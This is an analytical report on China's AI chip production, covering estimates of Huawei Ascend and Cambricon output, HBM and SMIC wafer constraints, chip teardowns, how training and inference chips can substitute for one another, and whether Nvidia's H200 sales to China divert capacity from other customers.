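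This supply was large enough to account for every Ascend chip in the estimates for both years. The 2025 chips contained about 1.46 million dies. Most of the 507,000 chips from 2024 were single-die 910Bs, so the 2024 chips contained at most about 760,000 dies. Together, the two years' chips required no more than about 2.2 million dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth were lost in packaging.

SMIC made some Ascend dies, according to Patel and colleagues, but how many cannot be inferred from the number of Ascends sold, because Huawei could have sold the same number if SMIC had made none. To produce 2.9 million working dies itself, SMIC would have needed 121,000 wafers at a 30 percent yield, or 290,000 at 12.5 percent. Making that many wafers would take three to six months of all its advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

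### Teardowns of the Ascend 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses. In October, it said multiple samples contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The logic dies came from TSMC, and the HBM was an older generation.

Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported that TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it. If so, Huawei was still using up old stock a year later, and the teardown does not show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei.

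A few samples cannot establish what share of 910Cs used foreign dies, especially if the samples all came from early batches. But McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority of the 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them. One of his reasons is that Huawei's first chips for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, which would be odd if SMIC could already make the 910C in large numbers. Epoch AI attributes the drop to SMIC's low yields on large dies. Both explanations could be right, since low yields would also have given Huawei a reason to use TSMC's dies for the 910C. Either way, Huawei's sales through 2025 are a poor guide to how many accelerators Chinese factories can make.

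Phone teardowns provide better evidence of what SMIC can make. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown confirmed that N+3, the process Huawei uses for the Ascend 950, works in a commercial phone processor, but it does not show how many of the 950's much larger dies work.

### The 2026 chips by source of memory

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each supply of memory could support. It counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100, so its total of 880,000 H100-equivalents implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

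| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from old or smuggled stock | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Some parts of this estimate are much better supported than others. Half of the chips are 950PRs, and their count comes from a reported Huawei plan, not from a model of what SMIC and CXMT could deliver. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported an expected total of 1.5 million, but that report also describes Huawei's expectations, so it is weak evidence that the chips were made.

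The plan also left little time. Reuters' sources said customers received samples in January and mass production would start in April, with full shipments in the second half of the year. If "mass production" meant starting wafers, and each took the eight months that JP Morgan estimates for SMIC, many of the 750,000 chips would not be ready until 2027. Huawei could have met the target if "mass production" meant a later stage, such as packaging.

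The supply of 950DTs with Chinese HBM is even less certain. CXMT's mass production of HBM was late, and one report from late November found no Chinese company making it in volume. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 950DTs would take half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects from all sources.

Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, because its foreign HBM was running out. They expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM, which is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although their figure was for 910Cs, with eight stacks each, and Epoch AI's is for 950DTs, with four. Epoch AI's total is much higher because of the other three rows of the table. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models, whereas Huawei plans to use it in half of its chips.

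### Output after the stockpile is gone

About 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips it cannot keep making without new foreign HBM. Most of that comes from 910Cs, which are 29 percent of the chips but provide 39 percent of the computing power because each has more arithmetic performance than a 950. Without the 910Cs and the smuggled memory, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. If CXMT and XMC also supplied no HBM, only the 950PRs would remain, equivalent to 380,000 H100s.

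Those 990,000 chips would need nearly 2 million working dies from SMIC. At the yield assumed earlier for the 950, SMIC could make that many dies from about 28,000 wafers, which is less than one month of its estimated advanced capacity. Old TSMC dies therefore matter less to future output than old HBM does.

Whether output falls in 2027 depends mainly on CXMT. If its HBM lines expand as Epoch AI assumes, and wafers take the same five months to become part of finished chips, about four times as many HBM wafers will go into chips finished in 2027 as in 2026. At 2026 yields, and with Huawei receiving 70 percent of the memory, that would be enough for 400,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Adding 750,000 950PRs would bring Huawei's total to between 780,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly matching its 2026 output without any foreign HBM. If CXMT's expansion runs a year late, Huawei's total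 would instead fall by more than 40 percent, to about 500,000.

As Huawei releases new designs, the number of chips it makes will become a less useful measure of the computing power it produces. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie writes that the 960DT, the training version, is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule. Epoch AI says that performance doubles with each generation on Huawei's roadmap, so Huawei could make fewer chips in 2027 and still produce more computing power. McGuire's case of 4 million chips in 2027 assumes that they are all 950s.

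### Cambricon and other designers

Cambricon is Huawei's largest Chinese rival with a published production target. The hardware site 3DTested, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that Cambricon hoped to triple its output to 500,000 accelerators in 2026, which implies about 170,000 in 2025. Gulf News reports that Huawei's shortages had helped Cambricon win customers. But the two companies compete for some of the same wafers, and the House committee cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. Cambricon is therefore probably less likely than Huawei to meet its target.

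Other designers include Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) lists both, along with Huawei and Cambricon, as gaining from the demand for domestic chips. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected the two leaders, Huawei and Cambricon, to gain share. Converting these market shares into numbers of chips requires knowing the size of the whole market.

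Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing power at about 80 percent. If that holds for 2026, all Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. IFP assumes that the other designers together make half as much as Huawei, which would bring the total to 1.3 million. Including the other designers therefore changes the Chinese total less than the choice of estimate for Huawei does.

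### Comparison with Nvidia

McGuire and Epoch AI both put Nvidia's 2025 output at about 4.5 million chips. For 2026, McGuire assumed 6.75 million, while Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. By Epoch AI's numbers, Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, with 26 times the total computing power.

The next table converts the other 2026 estimates to computing power in the same way, and takes "a few million" to mean 3 million.

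| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 23 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 300,000 910Cs | 240,000 | 1% |
| Bloomberg's sources, 700,000 chips | 520,000 | 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 650,000 | 3% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | 6% |
| White House officials, 3 million 910Cs | 2.4 million | 10% |

Nvidia's output is more than nine times Huawei's in every row, so all of these estimates contradict the claim that Huawei could soon replace Nvidia as the world's supplier. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the measure. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in arithmetic performance and 1.4 percent in memory bandwidth.

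The estimates vary too widely to settle how far imports could displace Chinese production. Imports of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be more than twice Huawei's output in the first row, so at least half of them would add to China's computing power. In the last row, Huawei's output is large enough that all of the imports could in principle displace domestic chips. The estimates also disagree about whether Huawei's production rose in 2026, which makes it hard to tell whether American policy has affected output.

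### Evidence that would narrow the range

Equipment records can show how much capacity a factory might have, but the machines may not stay where the seller delivered them. Allen's testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek* (2025), describes how two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American tools after saying that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. The companies had too few customers to use all the tools. According to Allen's industry sources, they agreed in late 2024 to sell some to SMIC, which needed them for its 7 nm line. Anyone estimating capacity from the original sales would have counted those tools at the wrong factories.

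Allen also shows that knowing SMIC's capacity would not be enough to estimate accelerator production. If SMIC used all of its expected 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm for Ascends, it could make millions of 910Cs a year, about as many as White House officials reportedly expected. Allen thought this unlikely because Huawei also needs those wafers for phones, laptops, data-centre processors and telecommunications equipment.

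Company accounts are of limited use for estimating accelerator production because SMIC does not report its 7 nm wafers separately and CXMT does not report its HBM sales. Huawei's revenue is an imperfect check because the company does not separate chips from complete servers or say how many chips it keeps for its own cloud.

The most useful evidence would be teardowns of Ascend 950s bought at different times in 2026 and 2027. SMIC's marks on the logic dies would confirm that Huawei no longer depends on the TSMC stock, and comparing samples would show when that changed. Identifying who made the 950DT's memory matters even more, because Huawei has not named the manufacturer. If the memory is Korean, Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM might be close to zero.

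## How far training and inference chips can stand in for each other

H100-equivalents measure only rated computing speed, but a chip that is slow at training can be nearly as good at inference as a much more powerful one. The number of Ascends that an H200 displaces, and the factory capacity this frees, therefore depend on how the buyer will use the chips.

### What each kind of work needs

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights or parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chip does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses.

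During prefill, the chip can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. It reads each weight from memory and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. During decode, the model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. At every step the chip must reread the weights, along with stored results from the earlier text (the "key-value cache"). It does little arithmetic on each byte it reads, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

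A chip can serve several users at once and use each weight for all of them. Let *F* be the operations it can do per second, *B* the bytes it can read per second and *b* the size of a weight in bytes. For a model with *N* parameters, processing *n* tokens together takes at least 2*Nn*/*F* seconds of arithmetic and *Nb*/*B* seconds of reading. The two times are equal when

*n* = *bF*/(2*B*).

A chip's speed is limited by memory bandwidth when it processes few tokens at once and by arithmetic when it processes many. Users cannot share reads of the key-value cache, because each has a separate one, so long conversations still need bandwidth even on a busy chip.

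Training processes huge batches of text and adjusts the weights after each batch. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the text, so training needs about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference. Arithmetic is the main limit on training, but a large run also uses tens of thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step. Epoch AI notes that chips sit idle until data arrives from other chips, which lowers the share of their rated performance that a developer can use.

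Reliability also matters much more in training than in inference. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once every five years. A group of eight chips serving users will have a failure about every seven and a half months, and other groups can take over its work. A training run on 10,000 chips will have a failure about every four hours, and each failure can stop the whole run until the developer restarts it from a saved copy.

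Huawei's chips are weakest in software and reliability. According to IFP, their software is prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Huawei does better on the links between chips. It rates the Ascend 950's link bandwidth at 2 terabytes (TB) per second, 2.5 times that of the 910C, while Nvidia rates the H200's at 0.9 TB per second. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large linked systems.

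### Three conversion rates

The table compares five chips using figures from IFP, Epoch AI, Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and Nvidia's specifications. Arithmetic speed is in PFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) on 8-bit numbers. The last column applies the formula above to 8-bit weights.

| Chip | Arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens processed together before arithmetic is the limit |
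|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 96 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 210 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 128 | 3.2 | 235 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 315 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 125 |

Matching one H200 takes about six H20s in arithmetic throughput but only 1.2 in memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT is also close to the H200 in memory bandwidth, with half the arithmetic throughput.

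How many of one chip it takes to replace another also depends on the precision of the numbers. Chips can work faster with shorter numbers, but they make more rounding errors. The Ascend 950 does 2 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers. The H200 can store weights in 4 bits but has to do the arithmetic in at least 8, so its limit stays at 2 PFLOPS. For prefill that can use 4-bit arithmetic, one Ascend 950 therefore matches one H200 in peak speed. Training benefits less from 4-bit arithmetic. IFP wrote in December 2025 that no frontier developer was yet known to have gained much speed by using it to train large models.

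| Chips needed to match one H200 | Training (8-bit arithmetic) | Prefill (4-bit arithmetic if available) | Decode (bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

These rates assume ideal conditions. Huawei's weaker software raises the number of Ascends a buyer needs, probably most for training. A busy service also decodes many answers at once. With 100 in progress, arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, already limits the H20's work with the weights. The H20's practical rate is then between 1.2 and 6, depending on the length of the conversations.

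The choice of conversion rate strongly affects estimates of released capacity. The earlier example compared chips by arithmetic throughput, so 200,000 imported H200s displaced 400,000 Ascend 950s. If the buyers wanted the chips for decode, the same imports would displace only 240,000 950DTs, releasing about 6,900 logic wafers instead of 11,500 and 960,000 HBM stacks instead of 1.6 million. Displacing the full number would also become possible in 2026, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs that year. If the H200s replaced 950PRs in decode, they would displace 600,000 chips and release about 17,000 wafers, enough for roughly 6 million phone processors.

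### One die with two memories

Huawei makes two chips from the Ascend 950 logic die by packaging it with different memory. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and is meant for prefill and recommendation systems, while the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0 and is meant for decode and training. Huawei calls both memories HBM, but Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

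Slow memory affects prefill the least, so Huawei can use slower, more plentiful memory for prefill and save scarce HBM for work that needs bandwidth. TrendForce says HiBL also lowers costs compared with the newest types of HBM.

This design makes factory capacity more interchangeable. The imaginary country from the first section had enough logic for 120,000 accelerators, packaging for 90,000 and HBM for 60,000. If every chip needed HBM, it could make only 60,000. If it also made a version that used ordinary memory, it could make another 30,000 before running out of packaging. It would also have less reason to use spare wafers for phone chips.

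A data centre can use both versions for one service. The 950PRs process the prompts (prefill) and pass the key-value caches over the links to 950DTs, which generate the answers (decode). A 950DT can replace a 950PR more easily than the reverse, because it can do prefill just as fast, while a 950PR decodes at only 40 percent of the 950DT's speed. A company with too many 950PRs therefore has to accept slow answers or leave some of the chips idle.

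Prices give a rough idea of how much bandwidth is worth. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, while the 950PR reportedly costs $7,000. At those prices, a 950DT buyer would pay about the same per unit of bandwidth as a 950PR buyer, but nearly three times as much per unit of arithmetic.

The split also means some imports could increase demand for a Chinese chip. A company that obtained H20s could use them for decode in place of 950DTs and buy 950PRs for prefill, where the H20 is weak.

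Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) reported in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order Huawei's 950PR after successful tests. Huawei had struggled to sell its earlier 910C to large private technology firms, even though the 910C has higher arithmetic throughput than the 950PR and twice its memory bandwidth. These buyers evidently considered more than rated performance.

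### The Ascend 960

In 2025, Huawei planned a single Ascend 960 (Fortune, 2025), but in September 2026 it split the chip into two versions as well. In *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, Cooter (2026) links the earlier launch of the 960DT, the version for training and decode, to Huawei's focus on connecting chips into large clusters.

The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB per second of bandwidth, 2.4 times the 950DT's, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Forrester's summary of the 2025 plan lists 2 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for the 960. If Huawei has kept that target, the 960DT will match the H200 on arithmetic and have twice its bandwidth, about nine months sooner than IFP expected.

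Huawei will also sell the 960 in a large linked system, or "supernode", with optical connections placed close to the processors. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei designed the system to train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters.

An early launch of the 960DT does not guarantee early supply, because the chip has twice the memory of the 950DT and a given amount of HBM will equip half as many. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so the extra computing power has to come from more or larger dies. Each chip would then need about twice as much logic silicon, and larger dies would also lower the yield. The 960 may still serve buyers better than two 950s, because a job that uses fewer chips needs less communication between them.

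Huawei has also changed its release order. The 950PR came out before the 950DT, probably because HBM was so scarce, but with the 960, the version that needs fast memory comes first. Huawei may expect a better supply of HBM in 2027, or it may have decided to give training customers priority for whatever HBM is available.

### Moving Nvidia chips from inference to training

If a company can serve its users with domestic chips, it can move the Nvidia chips it used for that work into training. The domestic chips then add to its training capacity even if they are never used to train a model. *DeepSeek，将采购16万颗华为AI芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes DeepSeek's strategy as moving its everyday work to domestic chips while keeping training on the hardware and software it trusts most.

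Let *V* be the number of Nvidia chips a company owns, *I* the number it would need to serve all its users and *R* the number that other chips can replace in that service. The number left for training is

*T* = *V* − max(0, *I* − *R*).

A company with 50,000 H200s might need 30,000 to serve its users, which leaves 20,000 for training. If it buys 36,000 Ascend 950DTs and 1.2 of them can replace an H200 in decode, *R* is 30,000. All 50,000 H200s can then be used for training, which increases training capacity by 150 percent without any training on Ascends. Buying more Ascends would not increase it further, since no H200s are left to move.

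Imported inference chips have the same effect. On the bandwidth rate, 36,000 H20s would free as many H200s as the Ascends do.

Growing demand can use up the gain. If the number of users doubles, *I* rises to 60,000, and a company with the 36,000 Ascends again has 20,000 H200s for training. It is still better off than without the Ascends, because then it could not have served all its users even with every H200 it had. But whether the Ascends add to training or to the number of users depends on which the company would otherwise have cut.

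DeepSeek seems likely to use at least some of its new capacity to serve more users. According to *国芯训练国模* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, DeepSeek says on its price page that a shortage of high-end computing power limits the service for V4-Pro, its large 2026 model. It expects the price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in volume. A lower price would attract more use, which the new chips would have to serve.

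Moving the Nvidia chips can also be difficult, because a company may have spread its inference servers over several cities to be near users, or connected them with a network too slow for training. The company gains most if the chips are already in one large cluster.

This division of labour makes imports less likely to displace Ascends. A company that trains on Nvidia's chips and serves users with Huawei's can buy H200s for training without cancelling any Ascend orders, and the H200s may lead to better models that attract more users. The H20 competes more directly with Huawei's chips because it is good at the work Chinese companies already use Ascends for. Per unit of arithmetic sold, H20s should therefore displace more Ascends than H200s do, provided that Huawei has enough chips for its sales to depend on demand.

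### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek quickly moved its models to Huawei's chips for inference. According to a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University, cited by Cailianshe, Huawei's leadership ordered its cloud division to support DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. Over the next few days, during the Lunar New Year holiday, the companies got the V3 and R1 models running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips.

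Training was much harder, and DeepSeek kept relying on Nvidia for it after its failed attempt in 2025. Low rated computing speed alone probably does not explain the failure, because DeepSeek could have compensated by using more chips. Unreliable hardware or software is harder to offset, since adding chips also adds failures. An unnamed senior American official said that DeepSeek also trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. After the model's release in April 2026, Huawei announced that all of its Ascend supernodes could run it.

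In June 2026, a Shenzhen team that included Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Shenzhen government (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a finished model and usually takes far less computing power than pretraining, which builds the model from raw text. The test shows that Huawei's software can split a very large model across chips and update it, but it is weak evidence of how reliable a cluster of 50,000 chips would be. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

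The best evidence of pretraining at scale comes from the delivery company Meituan. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model with more than a trillion parameters, and said it had done everything from pretraining to inference on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the AI company Zhipu trains its GLM models at a partly finished data centre that uses domestic chips and is planned to draw about one gigawatt. If these accounts are right, Chinese chips can pretrain large models, but the accounts do not show how much more time or money this took than it would have with Nvidia's chips.

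Cailianshe nevertheless wrote in November that a successful pretraining run by DeepSeek would be the first proof that a top Chinese model could be trained on domestic chips. Either it does not count LongCat-2.0 as a top model or it does not accept Meituan's statement as proof.

DeepSeek's own plans have become more ambitious. On 4 September 2026, Bloomberg reported its order for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei had designed and promoted these chips for training, but one of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek did not currently plan to train on them (Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian translation of the report). DeepSeek wanted even more of Huawei's best chips, but Huawei lacked the capacity, and the order could take more than a year to fill.

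DeepSeek's order of 160,000 950DTs equals 80,000 H200s in arithmetic throughput and about 133,000 in memory bandwidth, which is the more relevant measure for DeepSeek's intended use. Huawei may have trouble supplying enough memory for the order. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM assumes 96 gigabytes per chip. With the full 144 gigabytes, the same amount of memory would equip only 160,000 chips, so DeepSeek's order would use all of it.

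At the end of September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of software it had earlier published for Nvidia's chips, including a compiler and libraries for calculation and for communication between chips. Cailianshe points out that this software can support training as well as inference. On 3 November, Cailianshe reported, citing several people in the industry, that DeepSeek planned to pretrain its next model, V5, on Ascends. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats that report, so it is not independent confirmation.

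The plan for V5 and Bloomberg's report could both be accurate, since DeepSeek could have changed its mind within two months or could train V5 on Ascends other than the 160,000. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

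Huawei's chips are therefore better substitutes in training than they were in 2025, but still worse there than in inference. Liang (2026), a journalist at DigiTimes, wrote in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. If V5 succeeds, H200 imports would compete with Ascends for training orders too, and could displace more Ascends once Huawei can meet demand.

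### Reinforcement learning and controls on inference chips

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. Developers use it after pretraining, particularly for models that reason through a problem before answering. During the training run, the model generates many answers to each problem through ordinary decode, as it would in inference. A grader scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

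Training and generating answers can run on different chips. The chips that generate answers need regular copies of the new weights and send back text, which is a small amount of data. They do not have to exchange results with the training chips at every step of the calculation, so slower links between the two groups may be enough. If a chip generating answers fails, only the answers it was working on are lost.

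Suppose a company uses 10,000 H200s for reinforcement learning, 8,000 to generate answers and 2,000 to update the weights. (This split is invented, and the real one varies with the length of the answers.) If H20s replace H200s in proportion to memory bandwidth, 9,600 H20s could generate the answers, freeing the 8,000 H200s for pretraining. Measured by arithmetic speed, those H20s would replace only 1,600 H200s. The bandwidth rate is the favourable case for the H20, because developers often generate many answers at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. Very long answers move the rate back towards the bandwidth figure because each has a large key-value cache.

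Developers can also use inference chips to help develop new models, by generating training examples, testing models or running AI agents that assist with research. IFP expects this use of agents to become more important, and argues that a lead in inference capacity could help a country keep its lead in AI capabilities.

The American thresholds of October 2023 are based on arithmetic performance, so Nvidia could design the H20 with a sixth of the H200's arithmetic performance but five sixths of its memory bandwidth. The thresholds are reasonably well suited to slowing pretraining, since replacing one H200 with six H20s is expensive and awkward. They are much less suited to limiting reinforcement learning or the number of AI agents a country can run.

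Officials who count only a chip's arithmetic performance will therefore underestimate what an inference chip adds to Chinese training, both by freeing other chips and by generating answers for reinforcement learning. The H20 is still less useful to China than the H200. Officials could count memory bandwidth separately and judge a sale by both totals. A licence that restricted the buyer to inference would do little to keep the chips from aiding training, because the buyer could obey it and still use them to generate answers for a training run.

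## Whether chips made for China take capacity from other buyers

When TSMC and the memory makers have no spare capacity, a Chinese order can leave another customer with fewer chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. Nvidia could sell China finished chips that an American company would have bought, or fill Chinese orders with wafers, memory and packaging that would have gone into American orders. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

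### What the H200 shares with newer chips

IFP calls two chips "unit-rivalrous" when they use an identical part, so a part used in one is unavailable for the other. It calls them "capacity-rivalrous" when they use different parts that can be made with largely the same equipment. Unit rivalry has faster effects because Nvidia can move parts it already controls from one product to another, while capacity rivalry requires a supplier to change what it produces.

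| Chip | Logic process | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 4 nm (4N) | Six stacks of 8-layer HBM3e | CoWoS-S |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4 nm (4NP) | Eight stacks of 8-layer HBM3e | CoWoS-L |
| Google TPU v7 | 3 nm | 8-layer HBM3e | CoWoS-S |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 3 nm | HBM4 | CoWoS-L |

The H200 competes most directly with Blackwell for logic wafers. Their two 4 nm processes use the same core machines, and TSMC can switch a line between them by changing settings such as temperature and pressure. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses a 3 nm process. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD moving to 3 nm too. TSMC says its advanced processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and it has been converting older lines to 3 nm. Because Rubin uses a different process, a single H200 order takes no wafers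 from it, but steady H200 orders could delay the conversion of a line that Rubin needs.

The overlap in memory is even closer, because the B200 uses the same HBM3e stacks as the H200. Rubin uses HBM4 stacks, which are not interchangeable with HBM3e. However, SK Hynix and Micron, which have close to 80 percent of the HBM market, make the DRAM dies for both generations on the same process. Samsung uses a separate process for HBM4. How much HBM3e production reduces HBM4 output depends on which step is the bottleneck. According to IFP, SK Hynix's output depends at least as much on die-bonding machines, nearly all from one supplier, as on DRAM wafers.

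The effect on packaging is the least clear. CoWoS-S uses one large silicon interposer, while CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in an organic material. The two need different equipment to make the interposer but share some machines for later steps, such as attaching the dies. The H200 therefore competes for packaging capacity more directly with Google's TPU v7 than with Blackwell. Industry sources told IFP that the American company Amkor was packaging most of the H200s for China, under an agreement to use TSMC's technology. That would reduce the strain on TSMC's lines, though Amkor's capacity is unknown.

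### How scarce the inputs were in 2026

The best evidence on these shortages dates from late 2025 and early 2026. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times what TSMC could supply. The real gap was probably smaller, because customers who expect rationing may request more than they need. Still, some customers reportedly offered double the usual price. TSMC planned to expand 3 nm production to between 140,000 and 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but in every estimate IFP consulted, demand exceeded supply throughout the year. Reports that the older lines used for the H200 and Blackwell were fully booked covered only the period to mid-2026.

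Memory is the input most likely to have remained scarce in late 2026. SK Hynix had sold essentially all of its 2026 output by October 2025, and Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of demand. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50 percent during 2026, but it had about a fifth of the market, so this would add only about 10 percent to world supply, mostly HBM4. SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM factories, but IFP did not expect any of them to reach mass production before 2027.

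TSMC expected its CoWoS packaging capacity to remain sold out into 2026. Nvidia had booked more than half of that year's capacity and reportedly still expected a shortage until at least the middle of the year. Even if packaging became easier to get after that, shortages of memory or wafers could still limit chip production.

Nvidia's statements suggest that finished chips remained scarce. In November 2026, Colette Kress, then its acting chief executive, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China. She said the backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin would protect its revenue, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The backlog shows that buyers were waiting, but not which input was delaying their orders.

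### Nvidia's position and the March switch

Nvidia denies that its sales to China reduce supply for other customers. In September 2025 it said that selling the H20 had no effect on its supply of other products. In December it said that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers.

Chips already in stock could plausibly be sold to China without taking supply from other buyers. In late 2025 Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in inventory, while most buyers had moved on to Blackwell. According to IFP, combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. American companies still used the Hopper chips they had, and the price of renting an H200 in the cloud rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. These companies may have wanted more computing power, but not an older chip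 at the asking price.

IFP would count a sale from stock as diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the Chinese price. Nvidia reportedly offered H200s to Chinese buyers for about $27,000, which is less than the $30,000 to $34,000 in American online listings but more than the $17,000 to $19,000 some customers reportedly paid. The public prices therefore do not show whether Chinese buyers were offered a discount.

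Nvidia's position is harder to defend for newly made chips. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) argued that with supply this tight, extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers". In March 2026, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027 and said Nvidia would still fall short of demand. If he is right, making new H200s would reduce other customers' supply unless the H200s used inputs that neither Nvidia's newer chips nor its competitors' chips could use.

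In early 2026, Nvidia apparently moved capacity from the H200 to newer chips. It increased H200 production in January and had made about 250,000 more by early March, according to IFP. On 5 March, the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. On 17 March, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 manufacturing and had licences for "many customers in China", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

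IFP treats the switch as direct evidence that H200s and newer chips compete for capacity. It is good evidence that Nvidia can quickly change how it uses its reserved capacity, but weaker evidence of how many Rubins Nvidia gives up for each H200 it makes, because the two chips use different processes and memory. TSMC could not have started making Rubins on an H200 line the same week without converting the line. Nvidia may instead have swapped reserved 4 nm wafers for 3 nm ones, or mainly gained packaging capacity.

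Kress's remark in November also weakens Nvidia's earlier position. If Nvidia could leave the Chinese market without losing revenue because other customers were waiting, those customers probably wanted some of the capacity it had been using to make chips for China.

### What a diverted chip costs

An H200 is less powerful than a Blackwell chip such as the B200, but it uses much of the same material. An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight, so if memory limits production, each H200 takes the memory for three quarters of a B200. On this basis, IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. A B200 does about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and an H200 about 2.0 quadrillion, so the delayed B200s would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s.

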